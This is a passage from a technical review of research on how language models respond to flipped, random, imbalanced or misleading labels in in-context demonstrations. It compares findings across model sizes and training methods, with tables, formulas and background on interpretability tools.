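The two papers disagree partly because they measure success differently. Wei, Lu and colleagues asked whether accuracy fell clearly below 50%, but a model can react strongly to flipped labels without falling that far. For instance, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has reversed half its answers. The claim that small models ignore flipped labels is therefore wrong, though larger models may still follow them further.

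Even models of about a billion parameters respond to flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models of this size on classification tasks such as sentiment and hate speech. Three were transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The others were state-space models, which process text through a running internal state, or hybrids of the two designs. They consistently replaced each correct label with another option and scored the models against the new labels. All seven did better with demonstrations than without, and the models with attention, the mechanism transformers use to access earlier text, gained most from additional demonstrations.

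This is weaker evidence that models override their priors than it may seem. Without demonstrations, a model follows its prior, which presumably gives the wrong answer under the new labels most of the time. Its score therefore starts low, and could rise a lot even if the demonstrations only made the model unsure.

### Eight open models and up to eight examples

The title of Krishna Kumar's paper says that small language models "cannot" flip their labels. The main evidence is the "semantic override rate", which would be zero for any model. The paper's accuracies are informative, but they support a different conclusion.

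The paper covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy on SST-2, measured against the gold labels. The last column gives f, calculated from the scores with eight demonstrations.

| Model | 8 gold | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 53% |
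| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 48% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruct | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 11% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 35% |

The base Llama-3.1-8B model scored 90.5% with no demonstrations, but with eight demonstrations with flipped labels it scored 37.4%, well below chance. It followed the flipped labels more often than not, despite its strong prior for this task. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, its score fell from 92.2% to 41.1%.

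Most of the models lost more accuracy between four and eight flipped demonstrations than between two and four, with no sign that the losses had reached a limit. The results stop at eight demonstrations, a quarter of the 32 that Wei, Lu and colleagues used for a two-class task, and cannot show what the models would do with more.

A score below 50% with flipped labels does not always mean that the model overrode its prior. On the hate-speech dataset, Gemma-3-1B fell from 73.0% with gold labels to 35.9% with flipped ones, but it had scored only 30.2% without demonstrations. Its predictions without demonstrations therefore already differed from most of the gold labels, and the flipped labels mostly matched those predictions.

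Size is only loosely related to how often these models reverse their answers. In the Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model reversed fewer answers than either the 1-billion or the 12-billion one. The paper concludes that the failure to reverse answers does not depend on size between 1 and 12 billion parameters, but the table suggests that the models do differ and that training matters at least as much as size.

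### Whether many more examples close the gap

Kossen and colleagues expected the gap in certainty to be permanent, because it had stopped shrinking by the time their prompts filled the context window. Longer context windows make it possible to test this. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) included a flipped-label test, and later researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Krishna Kumar cites the work as showing that smaller models struggle to override their priors even with hundreds of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues write in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) that a model learned the flipped mapping in the same test.

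Bigelow and colleagues reran the task, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sentences from financial news with the three sentiment labels swapped. Their prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations. The model learned to give the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona in their other experiments. This result counts against Krishna Kumar's interpretation, at least for a recent model of 8 billion parameters.

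They explain the result with a model of how evidence builds up. The odds of a rule are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the logarithm of the odds after N consistent demonstrations is

log odds = log prior odds + γN^(1−α)

Here γ measures how informative each demonstration is, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later demonstrations count for less than early ones. The prior odds of a flipped rule are low, so the first term is negative, and the model switches to the flipped rule when the second term outweighs it. For example, if γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the two rules become equally likely after 16 demonstrations when the log prior odds are −4, and after 64 when they are −8. Doubling the log prior odds therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations required.

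When fitted to the flipped-label task, this equation predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.96. The tests also included steering, in which the researchers pushed the model's internal activations towards one of the two rules. The equation implies that a prior delays learning but never stops it. If α is close to 1, progress becomes so slow that a curve can look flat. This might explain the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw, but a good fit over 128 demonstrations doesn't rule out a real ceiling with more demonstrations. A high probability for the flipped label also doesn't show that the model is as certain as it would be with gold labels. Many demonstrations can change a small model's answers, but it is still unclear whether they remove the whole gap between flipped and gold labels.

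### Demonstrations and word meaning at four sizes

The studies so far mix differences in size with differences in training. Gao and Gao reduced this problem by using four base models from the Qwen3 family. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations, six per class, of an easy distinction: animals or food, English or Spanish, questions or statements, good or bad. They ran 96 pairs of prompts on each model. One prompt in each pair had natural labels and the other had flipped labels.

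They write R for the demonstrations' share of the margin and P for the share due to word meaning, so that

natural margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

The flipped margin is 1.07 − 1.10 = −0.03 nats for the smallest model and 3.90 − 2.85 = 1.05 nats for the largest. Raising e to the power of a margin gives the odds in favour of the label that the demonstrations imply.

| Size (parameters) | R | P | Natural margin | Flipped margin | Odds, natural labels | Odds, flipped labels |
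|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 9 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 27 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 221 to 1 | 1.42 to 1 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 846 to 1 | 2.86 to 1 |

In the smallest model, the two influences cancel almost exactly. In the largest model, the demonstrations multiply the odds of the flipped label by about 49 and the meaning of the words divides them by about 17, leaving odds of nearly 3 to 1. These figures are geometric averages over many prompts, so they do not translate directly into an accuracy.

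Wei, Lu and colleagues had presumed that larger models have stronger priors and found it striking that they override them anyway. The Qwen3 figures show how both can be true. From the smallest model to the largest, P grew 2.6 times, but R grew 3.6 times. (Gao and Gao link the trend to attention heads that hold back the influence of word meaning.)

The figures also suggest that the ability might have looked emergent because accuracy depends only on whether a margin is above or below zero. If R gradually overtakes P, the margins of many queries can cross zero within a fairly narrow range of model sizes, and accuracy then changes abruptly even though nothing inside the model does. The size at which this happens will depend on the task and on how the model family was trained, so there is no reason to expect one threshold for all models.

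This series is the most direct evidence that size shifts the balance towards the demonstrations, because it measures both sides of that balance on the same prompts. However, four models from one family are a small sample, the largest has only 8 billion parameters, and the 95% interval around the 1.7-billion-parameter model's flipped margin includes zero.

### What instruction tuning changes

Flan-PaLM learned from unrelated labels better than PaLM did. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 9.6 points higher on average, nearly matching the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The benefit varied by dataset, with the tuned model leading by 28 points on SST-2 but trailing by 23 on SUBJ. When the labels were flipped, every Flan-PaLM model stayed closer to the gold labels than the PaLM model of the same size, on every dataset tested. Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens a model's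 ability to learn from demonstrations, but strengthens its reliance on word meaning more.

This is plausible because instruction-tuning prompts usually describe the task and use meaningful labels, so a model can often answer correctly without using the demonstrations. Training then rewards it for relying on the task description and the usual meanings of the labels.

The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Krishna Kumar tested show a similar difference. Replacing eight gold demonstrations with eight flipped ones lowered the base model's average score over the eight datasets by about 32 points and the instruction-tuned model's by about 26. However, the prompts also included an instruction to classify the text in the ordinary way. A tuned model may follow that instruction more closely, which would make it seem to rely more on the meaning of the labels than it does. This explanation fits Flan-PaLM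 less well, since its prompts used a bare "Input" and "Output" format by default.

Gao and Gao compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same prompts for both:

| Qwen3-4B | R | P | P/R | Flipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Instruction tuning made the influence of the demonstrations and the influence of word meaning each about 2.5 times as strong, so the balance between them hardly changed. The model became far more decisive with natural labels, where the average odds rose from 221:1 to more than 1,000,000:1. With flipped labels, the odds rose only from 1.4:1 to 1.7:1.

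Gao and Gao present this as agreeing with the 2023 result, because the tuned model still follows word meaning to a large extent, but the two results agree only partly. Multiplying every margin by the same number cannot change which label wins, so this scaling would not have stopped Flan-PaLM from following flips that PaLM followed. For that, P would have to rise relative to R, and in Qwen3 it rose very little. The two families had different post-training, so both results may be right, but they don't support the general conclusion that instruction tuning makes models resist flipped labels.

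### A theory of noise, and its limits

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to derive the effect of model size mathematically in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* Their first model is a single layer of simplified attention that learns linear regression from its prompt. Each input is a list of features, and its label is a number computed from those features using hidden weights that are new for every prompt. After M labelled inputs, the model predicts the label of a query.

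The size of this toy model is r, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of size r uses the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. If it was trained on long prompts, its expected squared error is roughly

error ≈ U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²] / M

S is the part of the label's variance that comes from directions the model uses, U is the part from directions it ignores, and σ² is the variance of random errors in the labels. A larger r reduces U because the model ignores fewer directions, but it also amplifies the noise. If the small model already uses every relevant direction, U is zero, and increasing r to r′ only adds error, by about (r′ − r)(S + σ²)/M. For example, with M = 16 demonstrations and S = σ² = 1, increasing r from 4 to 12 adds an error of about 8 × 2/16 = 1, which is as large as the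 variance of the true labels.

The second model handles classification. The label is the product of two hidden features, each +1 or −1, and the model's size is its number of attention heads. A small version has just enough heads to cover the important features, while a large one covers all the features. If two of eight features are important, the large version lets in twice as much irrelevant variation as the small one.

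This is a reasonable account of why random labelling errors might hurt a larger model more. It doesn't explain overriding a prior, because neither toy model has a large version that follows a full flip and a small version that resists it. In the regression model, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of the prediction, whatever the model's size. The hidden weights are equally likely to have either sign, so there is no prior to override. In the classification model, the heads come in pairs with opposite signs, and flipping every label leaves the output unchanged at either size.

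Shi and colleagues tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per prompt and 1,000 queries per dataset, repeated with five random seeds. As the share of flipped labels grew, the larger models lost more accuracy, while the small models' accuracy stayed fairly steady and was seldom worse than guessing. The pattern appeared in both chat and base models and was, if anything, stronger in base models. These results support the trend that Wei, Lu and colleagues reported, and they come from models whose sizes are public.

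Another test fits the idea that larger models take in more of the prompt. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured how strongly the label attended to each part. Llama-2-13B attended mainly to the original review, while Llama-2-70B attended to both the review and the added sentence. But the researchers measured only the final layer on 100 prompts, and attention to a sentence does not establish that it affected the answer.

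### Training a model to follow arbitrary labels

If instruction tuning teaches a model to rely on label words, different training should be able to teach it to rely on the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They trained it on 22 classification datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. Each training prompt had between 2 and 10 demonstrations per class. Without instructions or meaningful labels, the model had to infer what each symbol stood for from the way inputs and symbols were paired.

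They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with four demonstrations per class and symbols that had not appeared in training. The table gives average accuracy with instructions in the prompt. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Flan-PaLM | Ordinary labels, before → after | Unrelated labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 |
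| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |

In the flipped-label test, the researchers used only two-class datasets and counted an answer as correct if it followed the flipped labels. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 points in the smallest model, 33.7 in the middle one and 34.0 in the largest, although the training had included no flipped labels. The tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as the original PaLM models or better, so symbol tuning largely restored the ability they had lost through instruction tuning.

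The models' average accuracy with flipped labels was still not significantly better than guessing. They clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets, including SUBJ, but not on others. The smallest model also lost about six points of accuracy with ordinary labels. The researchers suggest it may have overfitted and neglected useful knowledge.

If labelled data is available for a single task, a model can instead be fine-tuned directly on that task. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, trained models on prompts that contained demonstrations of the task. On the same 11 datasets, with at most 100 examples each, a Gemma-2 model with 2 billion parameters averaged 84.3%, up from 74.9% with prompting alone. The symbol-tuned Flan-PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored about the same, but fine-tuning on individual tasks requires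 a separate training run for each one.

Symbol tuning has a drawback for prompt safety. Training a model to follow a user who redefines "positive" also makes it more likely to follow wrongly labelled examples, because the model cannot distinguish a deliberate definition from a mistake.

### The missing tests on current models

A brief search found no full-flip test on a frontier model released in 2025 or 2026, though it could have missed one. The recent experiments mostly use small open models. The largest model Krishna Kumar tested had 12 billion parameters, and the largest Gao and Gao tested had 8 billion. Bigelow and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on personas but not on flipped labels. The evidence on very large models still comes mainly from PaLM and text-davinci-002.

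If the size trend continues, today's largest models may follow flipped labels readily, but this is a guess because their post-training is very different from Flan-PaLM's. They can also reason before they answer, whereas the main flipped-label experiments took the label straight after the query. A model that reasons first might detect that every review in the prompt has the wrong label. None of these experiments tested whether it would then interpret the reversal as what the user wanted or as a mistake.

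## How the mix, order and similarity of examples change the effect

Two prompts with the same number of wrong labels can have very different effects. Suppose a prompt has four positive and four negative reviews, and an annotator has mislabelled two of them. If there is one error in each class, the prompt still has four labels of each kind. If both errors turn "negative" into "positive", it has six "positive" labels and two "negative" ones, which makes the model more likely to predict "positive" for any query. The effect also depends on where the errors appear in the prompt and how closely the mislabelled texts resemble the query.

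### Majority-label, recency and common-token bias

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four correctly labelled film reviews in every possible order. Changing only the order could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability, and a similar sensitivity to the choice of examples, to three biases.

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt. When the prompt had only one demonstration, GPT-3 often just repeated that demonstration's label, so adding one correct example could lower accuracy. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

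Recency bias, the tendency to give answers that appear near the end of the prompt, can outweigh the most common label among the examples. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 answered "negative" almost 90% of the time. In a test of factual knowledge with four demonstrations, GPT-3 gave the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and the last one's 16.1 points more often.

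Common-token bias is a model's preference for words that are frequent in its pretraining data. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, even though the dataset's classes are equally common.

One labelling error can trigger the first two biases together. It moves a label from one class to the other, which changes the difference between the two counts by two. If the error is in the last demonstration, it also changes the most recent label.

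These biases mostly shift the model's answers toward one label without harming its ability to tell the classes apart. Zhao and colleagues found that one prompt made GPT-3 answer "positive" too often, but that requiring a probability of at least 0.68 for that answer, instead of 0.5, would have given 94% accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy can hide such a shift if the queries lean the same way as the prompt. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) covers a task in which a model judges whether a step of reasoning is correct, after reading between 128 and 1,024 past judgments. Between 66% and 95% of those judgments were "correct", and so were most of the right answers to the queries. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy:

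balanced accuracy = (accuracy on correct steps + accuracy on incorrect steps) / 2

If 90% of the queries were correct steps, a model that always answered "correct" would have 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Order effects appear in recent work as well as in the older results on GPT-3. In *Seeing the Unseen*'s tests of illicit-advertising detection, accuracy fell when demonstrations with the same label were grouped together. Whether the label nearest the query was "illicit" or "benign" significantly changed the share of harmless texts that the model flagged. Order mattered less with more demonstrations.

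### Balanced prompts that still give one answer

A model can favor one label even when the prompt contains equal numbers of examples for each. Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. Two predict one token after another, as most language models do, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. With eight examples with alternating labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the same label at least 80% of the time for 13 of the 18 pairs on which the researchers could read its output reliably. Qwen3.5-9B did so for 7 of the 20 pairs. With "circle" and "square" as labels, all five models answered "circle" almost regardless of the query.

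This study also casts doubt on word frequency as the source of common-token bias. When one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model favored the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. The model's preference without demonstrations predicted the direction of the bias better, in 33 of 45 cases.

Some order effects ran against recency. When the labels alternated between "true" and "false", starting with "true", Llama-3 favoured "true" in prompts with an even number of demonstrations, which end in "false", and "false" in prompts with an odd number. One likely explanation is that the model continued the pattern. Liu found a similar effect in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, whose accuracy was 72 to 81 points lower when "cat" and "dog" strictly alternated than when the prompts were shuffled. The alternating prompts ended in "dog" and Liu scored queries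 about dogs, so continuing the pattern would give the wrong answer, "cat". A random order is probably safer than alternating the labels, even though alternation looks neutral.

### Predictions lean towards the nearest rule

A prompt can also contain two different rules for assigning labels. Kossen and colleagues combined demonstrations that had gold labels with demonstrations that had flipped ones, in three arrangements:

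- N gold demonstrations followed by N flipped ones
- N flipped demonstrations followed by N gold ones
- gold and flipped demonstrations in alternation

After 2N demonstrations, all three prompts contain the same number of examples of each rule. A learner that gave every example equal weight would make the same predictions in each case. The models' predictions differed significantly on almost every combination of model and task. They leaned towards the flipped rule when the flipped demonstrations came last, and towards the gold rule when the gold ones did. The predictions began to change immediately after the switch. (The researchers ran this test only with models and tasks where flipped labels alone had worked well.)

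This preference for the rule in recent demonstrations is different from recency bias, which favours a recent label regardless of the query. Suppose the last four demonstrations have flipped labels, two "positive" and two "negative". Because the labels are balanced, a preference for frequent recent labels would have little effect, but a preference for the recent rule would make the model call a good review "negative" and a bad one "positive".

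In a two-class task, half the labels in each of the three prompts are wrong, the same proportion as with random labels. An average over random prompts therefore doesn't show how outcomes vary with where the errors fall. Kossen and colleagues also see a risk for methods that use the prompt to make a model behave well, since later user input could easily override what came before.

### Prompts in which every label is the same

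Liu's experiment tests an extreme case of majority-label bias. In the main task, a base model read a short description and answered "dog" or "cat". The table shows its accuracy on descriptions of dogs after eight demonstrations. The ± figures are presumably the spread across random seeds.

| Model | All labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% ± 27 |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% ± 35 |
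| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% ± 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% ± 25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% ± 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% ± 7 |

Qwen3-8B provides the cleanest comparison because the smaller models were unreliable even with balanced labels. Accuracy also collapsed on other tasks. After eight identical labels, three of the models had less than 15% accuracy when they judged sentiment, temperature or size. Pythia-1B's accuracy stayed at 0% when the number of demonstrations was doubled to 16.

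Two instruction-tuned models also lost 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the same kind of plain prompt. When Liu formatted the prompt as a chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with identical labels than with balanced ones. Deployed chat models may therefore be less vulnerable, but two models are too few to tell.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. Liu interprets this drop as a threshold, but the position of the "dog" label may explain it more simply. In another of Liu's tests, adding one correct "dog" demonstration in the last position raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while adding it in the first position did nothing. If the position of the one "dog" label varied between the prompts with seven "cat" labels, the 42% could be an average of prompts that nearly always worked and prompts that nearly always failed.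 The prompts with eight "cat" labels had no "dog" label to place near the query, which would explain the 0%.

Liu also tested whether the collapse was only a large shift like the one Zhao and colleagues had described. Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the model's bias with an empty query such as "N/A" and corrects its probabilities to offset it. This raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the dog and cat task from 0% to 60%. Liu counts the 40 points still missing from a perfect score as damage that a shift cannot explain. But the same model got only 56% right with balanced labels in the main test, so much of that gap may be ordinary error.

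To find where the labels take effect, Liu copied internal activations from a run with a balanced prompt into a run with eight "cat" labels. Replacing the attention output at three of Pythia-1B's 16 layers raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run.

### Wrong labels or a missing class

The all-"cat" prompts could have contained three different things:

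- eight descriptions of cats, in which case every label was correct
- four cats and four dogs, in which case half the labels were wrong
- eight descriptions of dogs, in which case every label was wrong

The first would test only imbalance, and the other two would combine imbalance with mislabelling. Liu's paper does not state which of the three it used. It describes the comparison prompts as having correct labels and calls the repeated label "misleading", which suggests mislabelling but does not confirm it. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

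Other evidence shows that leaving out a class can lower performance on its own. Long and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models five correctly labelled demonstrations, all from classes other than the query's. In a two-class task, this is the first of the three possibilities above. Average performance over nine datasets was well below that with randomly chosen demonstrations. The models were worse at telling the classes apart and more often gave answers outside the permitted labels.

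When all five demonstrations instead came from the query's own class, Mistral and Llama 2 got better at choosing the right class, while ChatGPT and GPT-3 got worse if the demonstrations were picked at random from that class. All four models were less likely to answer with a permitted label in the required format, presumably because the demonstrations showed only one of the possible answers.

A correctly labelled pool of examples can still produce a harmful prompt if the system happens to select examples from only one class.

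### Bayesian explanations of the collapse

Liu argues that these results are inconsistent with accounts of in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On such accounts, a model has met many tasks in its training text and uses the demonstrations to work out which of them it now faces. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that under mild assumptions a model trained on a mixture of tasks can efficiently learn those tasks from a prompt, and that this is mostly a matter of identifying the task. A Bayesian learner's prediction is

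p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | query, task) × p(task | demonstrations)

with the sum taken over all the tasks it considers.

One of those tasks could be to answer "cat" every time. Suppose a learner considers only this task and the task of naming the animal, and expects 5% of labels to be wrong if the task is to name the animal. If four of the eight descriptions are of dogs and all the labels are "cat", four labels must be errors if the task is to name the animal. The evidence then favours the constant answer by about 200,000 to 1, which is 1/(0.95⁴ × 0.05⁴). If all eight descriptions are of cats, both tasks fit the labels, and the evidence favours the constant answer by only 1.5 to 1 (1/0.95⁸). So this learner would collapse to "cat" if half the labels were wrong, unless it began with very strong confidence that the task was to name the animal. If all the labels were correct, the same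 collapse would be hard to explain this way. Whether this explanation fits therefore depends on the missing detail about the inputs.

Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant answer, and bases the objection mainly on the prompts with nonsense labels. When all the labels were "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of their probability. Varying the nonsense words did not make "dog" likely again. Liu reasons that varied nonsense fits no coherent task, so a Bayesian learner should return to sensible answers.

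But a Bayesian learner could infer that the answer is one of a few made-up words. Each prompt had eight labels drawn from five words, so three of the words appeared twice. This repetition would be very unlikely if any word could serve as a label, so it is good evidence that the set is small. "Dog" also had hardly any probability to regain. In the four-way version of the task, three models gave it 0.2% or less before seeing any demonstrations, although they usually ranked it above the other animals.

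Demonstrated labels get a large advantage, but other answers remain possible, so the figures also do not support Liu's description of these labels as an exhaustive vocabulary. In the test with five nonsense words, a third or more of the probability went to other words. In the four-way task without "dog" among the labels, "dog" still had a probability of 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.41 in Qwen3-8B.

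Liu's second argument is that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured the correct answer almost every time, and later layers then reversed this. Liu says a Bayesian calculation would not find the right answer and then discard it. But Bayesian accounts describe which predictions follow from which prompts, not the order of the steps inside the model. In the formula above, the correct answer under the animal-naming task is one of the terms, and another answer can still be more probable once the learner weights the tasks.

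The effect of order is better evidence against a simple Bayesian account. A simple Bayesian learner treats demonstrations as interchangeable, so it would make the same prediction in any order, but moving one demonstration from first to last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The results from Kossen and colleagues' three arrangements also conflict with this account. These results do not rule out every Bayesian account, because a learner that expects the task to change partway through a text should give more weight to recent examples.

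### Copying labels from similar demonstrations

The effect of a wrong label also depends on the text it is attached to. Min and colleagues had found that random labels barely hurt performance, but some of the same researchers soon found an exception. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) compared randomly chosen demonstrations with the ones most similar to each query, using GPT-J on three sets of reviews. Random labels made little difference with randomly chosen demonstrations but did much more harm with similar ones.

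They explain this by a copying effect, in which the model tends to repeat the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the query. In one of their examples, the query and one demonstration both complain that a music player is not worth its price. The model answered "great" when that demonstration was labeled "great", and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible".

To measure the effect, the experiment included the query itself among the demonstrations, with either a correct or an incorrect label. The table shows how often the model's answer matched that label on CR, a set of product reviews.

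| Label on the identical demonstration | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Incorrect | 73.9% | 81.7% |

On CR, which has two classes, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 26.1% when this one label was wrong. By comparison, when the researchers chose the 16 demonstrations at random, giving all of them random labels lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 82.3%.

In a further comparison, Lyu and colleagues changed only the similarity of the texts. They took sentences from a large text collection and gave them random labels. GPT-J scored 77.8% on CR with randomly chosen sentences but 62.1% with the sentences nearest to each query, below the 73.2% it scored without demonstrations. The researchers then replaced each nearest sentence with the one beside it in the collection, which is usually on the same subject but less similar to the query. They also changed the demonstration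 labels to synonyms of the permitted answers, so that the model could not copy them directly. The score rose to 80.1%, as one would expect if copying had caused the loss. Similar sentences did much less harm on some of the other datasets and helped on a few.

Copying the label of a similar example helps when the labels are right, because similar texts usually belong to the same class. Long and colleagues found that selecting similar demonstrations made models considerably better at telling classes apart. But when they used only demonstrations from classes other than the query's, similar ones did more harm than random ones, even though every label was correct. A system that retrieves similar examples therefore benefits more from a correctly labeled pool, but is also more vulnerable to a wrong label on a text close to the query.

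### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Demonstrations can mislead a model even when every label is right and both classes are present. Qiu and colleagues found this in a test with negated film reviews. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews as the share of edited demonstrations grows. The last column shows a control in which neutral statements (for example, that the sun rises in the east) replaced all the reviews in the demonstrations.

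| Model | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | Half edited | All edited | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
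| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |

Most models' scores barely changed until more than half the demonstrations were edited, and those of the largest recent models hardly changed at all. The neutral statements lowered scores much less than the edited reviews did, so the edited reviews must have done more than remove useful examples. Larger models did not always do better. With all demonstrations edited, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still scored 97.3%, more than the 70-billion-parameter one.

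The researchers' explanation is that a model also infers from demonstrations what kind of text is likely to follow. If so, edited demonstrations should improve accuracy on edited queries, and in most models they did. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on edited queries rose from 48.0% with ordinary demonstrations to 88.7% with edited ones. But the explanation does not account for two small models that got worse on edited queries as well, with Gemma-4-2B falling from 46.1% to 28.8% and Qwen3.5-2B from 39.2% to 15.8%.

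In a related result, Llama-2-7B's score on complex math word problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when the demonstrations contained irrelevant numbers, even though their solutions were correct. The two larger Llama 2 models did not lose accuracy.

Here too, edited reviews that kept the wording of the originals did more harm than longer, less similar ones, at least when they made up a small share of the prompt. The effect of position varied by model. The next table shows accuracy when 24 of the 32 film reviews were edited.

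| Position of the edited reviews | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 88.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| First | 81.1 | 83.4 | 89.8 |
| Middle | 74.8 | 95.9 | 93.5 |
| Last | 77.6 | 97.1 | 95.4 |

For Llama-2-7B, edited reviews near the query did more harm than the same number at the start, as recency bias would predict. In the other two models, they did the most harm at the start. Moving doubtful examples away from the query would therefore have protected Llama-2-7B somewhat but made the other two models perform worse.

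## How a model turns example labels into an answer

Changing a prompt and recording the answer can show that a wrong label matters, but not how it changes the prediction. To study how, researchers measure and alter the numbers inside a model while it processes the prompt. Gao and Gao traced a label's path in detail, using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Two other groups studied the internals of models given incorrect demonstrations, and one concluded that a model can reach the right answer partway through its computation and then overwrite it.

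### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). This list is the token's residual stream. Each layer adds to what is already there:

residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, while attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, every earlier token has a key, which affects how much weight the head gives that token, and a value, the information the head copies from it. The head compares each key with the current token's query vector to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's residual stream into a probability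 for every possible next token.

Activation patching tests whether a component causes a behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies the component's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. A knockout is a cruder test that replaces a component's output with zero or its average.

The logit lens changes nothing in the model. It takes the residual stream at an earlier layer and applies the conversion that the model normally performs only at the end:

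p(next token, read at layer ℓ) = softmax(W × normalised residual stream at layer ℓ)

Here W is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the layers after ℓ.

### Function vectors and shuffled labels

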